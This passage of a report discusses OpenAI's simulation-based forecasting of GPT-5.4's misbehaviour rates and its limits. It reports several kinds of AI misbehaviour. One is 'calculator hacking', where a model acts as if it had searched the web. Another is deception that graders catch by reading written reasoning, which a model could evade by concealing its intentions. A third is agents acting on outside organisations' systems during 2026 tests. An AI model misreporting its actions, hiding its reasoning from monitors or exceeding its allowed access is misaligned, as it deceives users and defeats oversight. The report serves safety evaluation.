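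The simulation did better than the existing tests on most measures. Where the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

A baseline that assumed no change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues note that the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems, because the baseline was by definition off by at least that factor in the first group, and nobody knew before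 the release which categories would be in it. In the button-pressing study, the experts were also less accurate than a benchmark that assumed full stability, because they expected changes that did not happen.

OpenAI registered its first forecasts before it released GPT-5.4, then revised them after the release with an improved simulation. No one on the team looked at the real rates until the revised forecasts were registered. After seeing the results, the team corrected two errors in the baselines.

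| Version of the forecasts | Timing | Better than assuming no change? | Better than existing tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised | After release, before the team saw the rates | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected | After the team saw the rates | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either baseline. Each test had at most 20 categories, so a modest advantage would have been hard to detect.

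#### The largest miss

GPT-5.1 introduced a misbehaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues applied their simulation method to that release in retrospect and found that it would have caught the problem before users encountered it. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

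To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so the openings were correct and any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors remained. With a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the method, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next month. The team suspects the errors came from a difference in how the simulation and the live product generated replies, and has since removed that difference.

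#### Where the simulation cannot see

A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above about 1 in 35,000 replies, and its audit of real conversations found none. The prediction doesn't cover rarer kinds, and it depends on the audit catching every kind that appears at least ten times in some 700,000 replies.

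The method replays old conversations with a model, so it cannot show what people will do with a new tool added in a release. Use also shifts while a single model is deployed. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the product during that time may explain some of this. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The graders read the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they could miss it if the model concealed its intentions there.

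Agents are the hardest to forecast because each action changes the files and systems that the next action depends on. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had help such as a copy of the original code and examples of past responses, a second model did no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones. Without that help, the second model picked out the real session 88% of the time. In this setting, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, though this is an easier test than forecasting a new model.

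Outsiders can try the method on public data, but the forecasts are less accurate. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time.

The baselines did not include human forecasts. An expert who had seen the old rates and knew how the new model's training differed might have predicted some categories better than the simulation did, or expected changes that did not happen. OpenAI could test this by asking staff for their forecasts when it registers the simulated ones.

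### Forecasts before the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had acted on outside organisations' systems during tests. The forecasts described above did not cover such events. The closest question in the CRUX survey was whether an agent would take a catastrophic action, but it covered only the research runs. Two of 11 respondents expected such an action. OpenAI's simulation used chats and staff coding sessions, which did not include agents under test. It is unclear whether anyone else estimated the probability of such an event beforehand. If a company made a forecast privately, outsiders could now make little use of it unless they could verify its date, as they could for the GPT-5.4 forecast.
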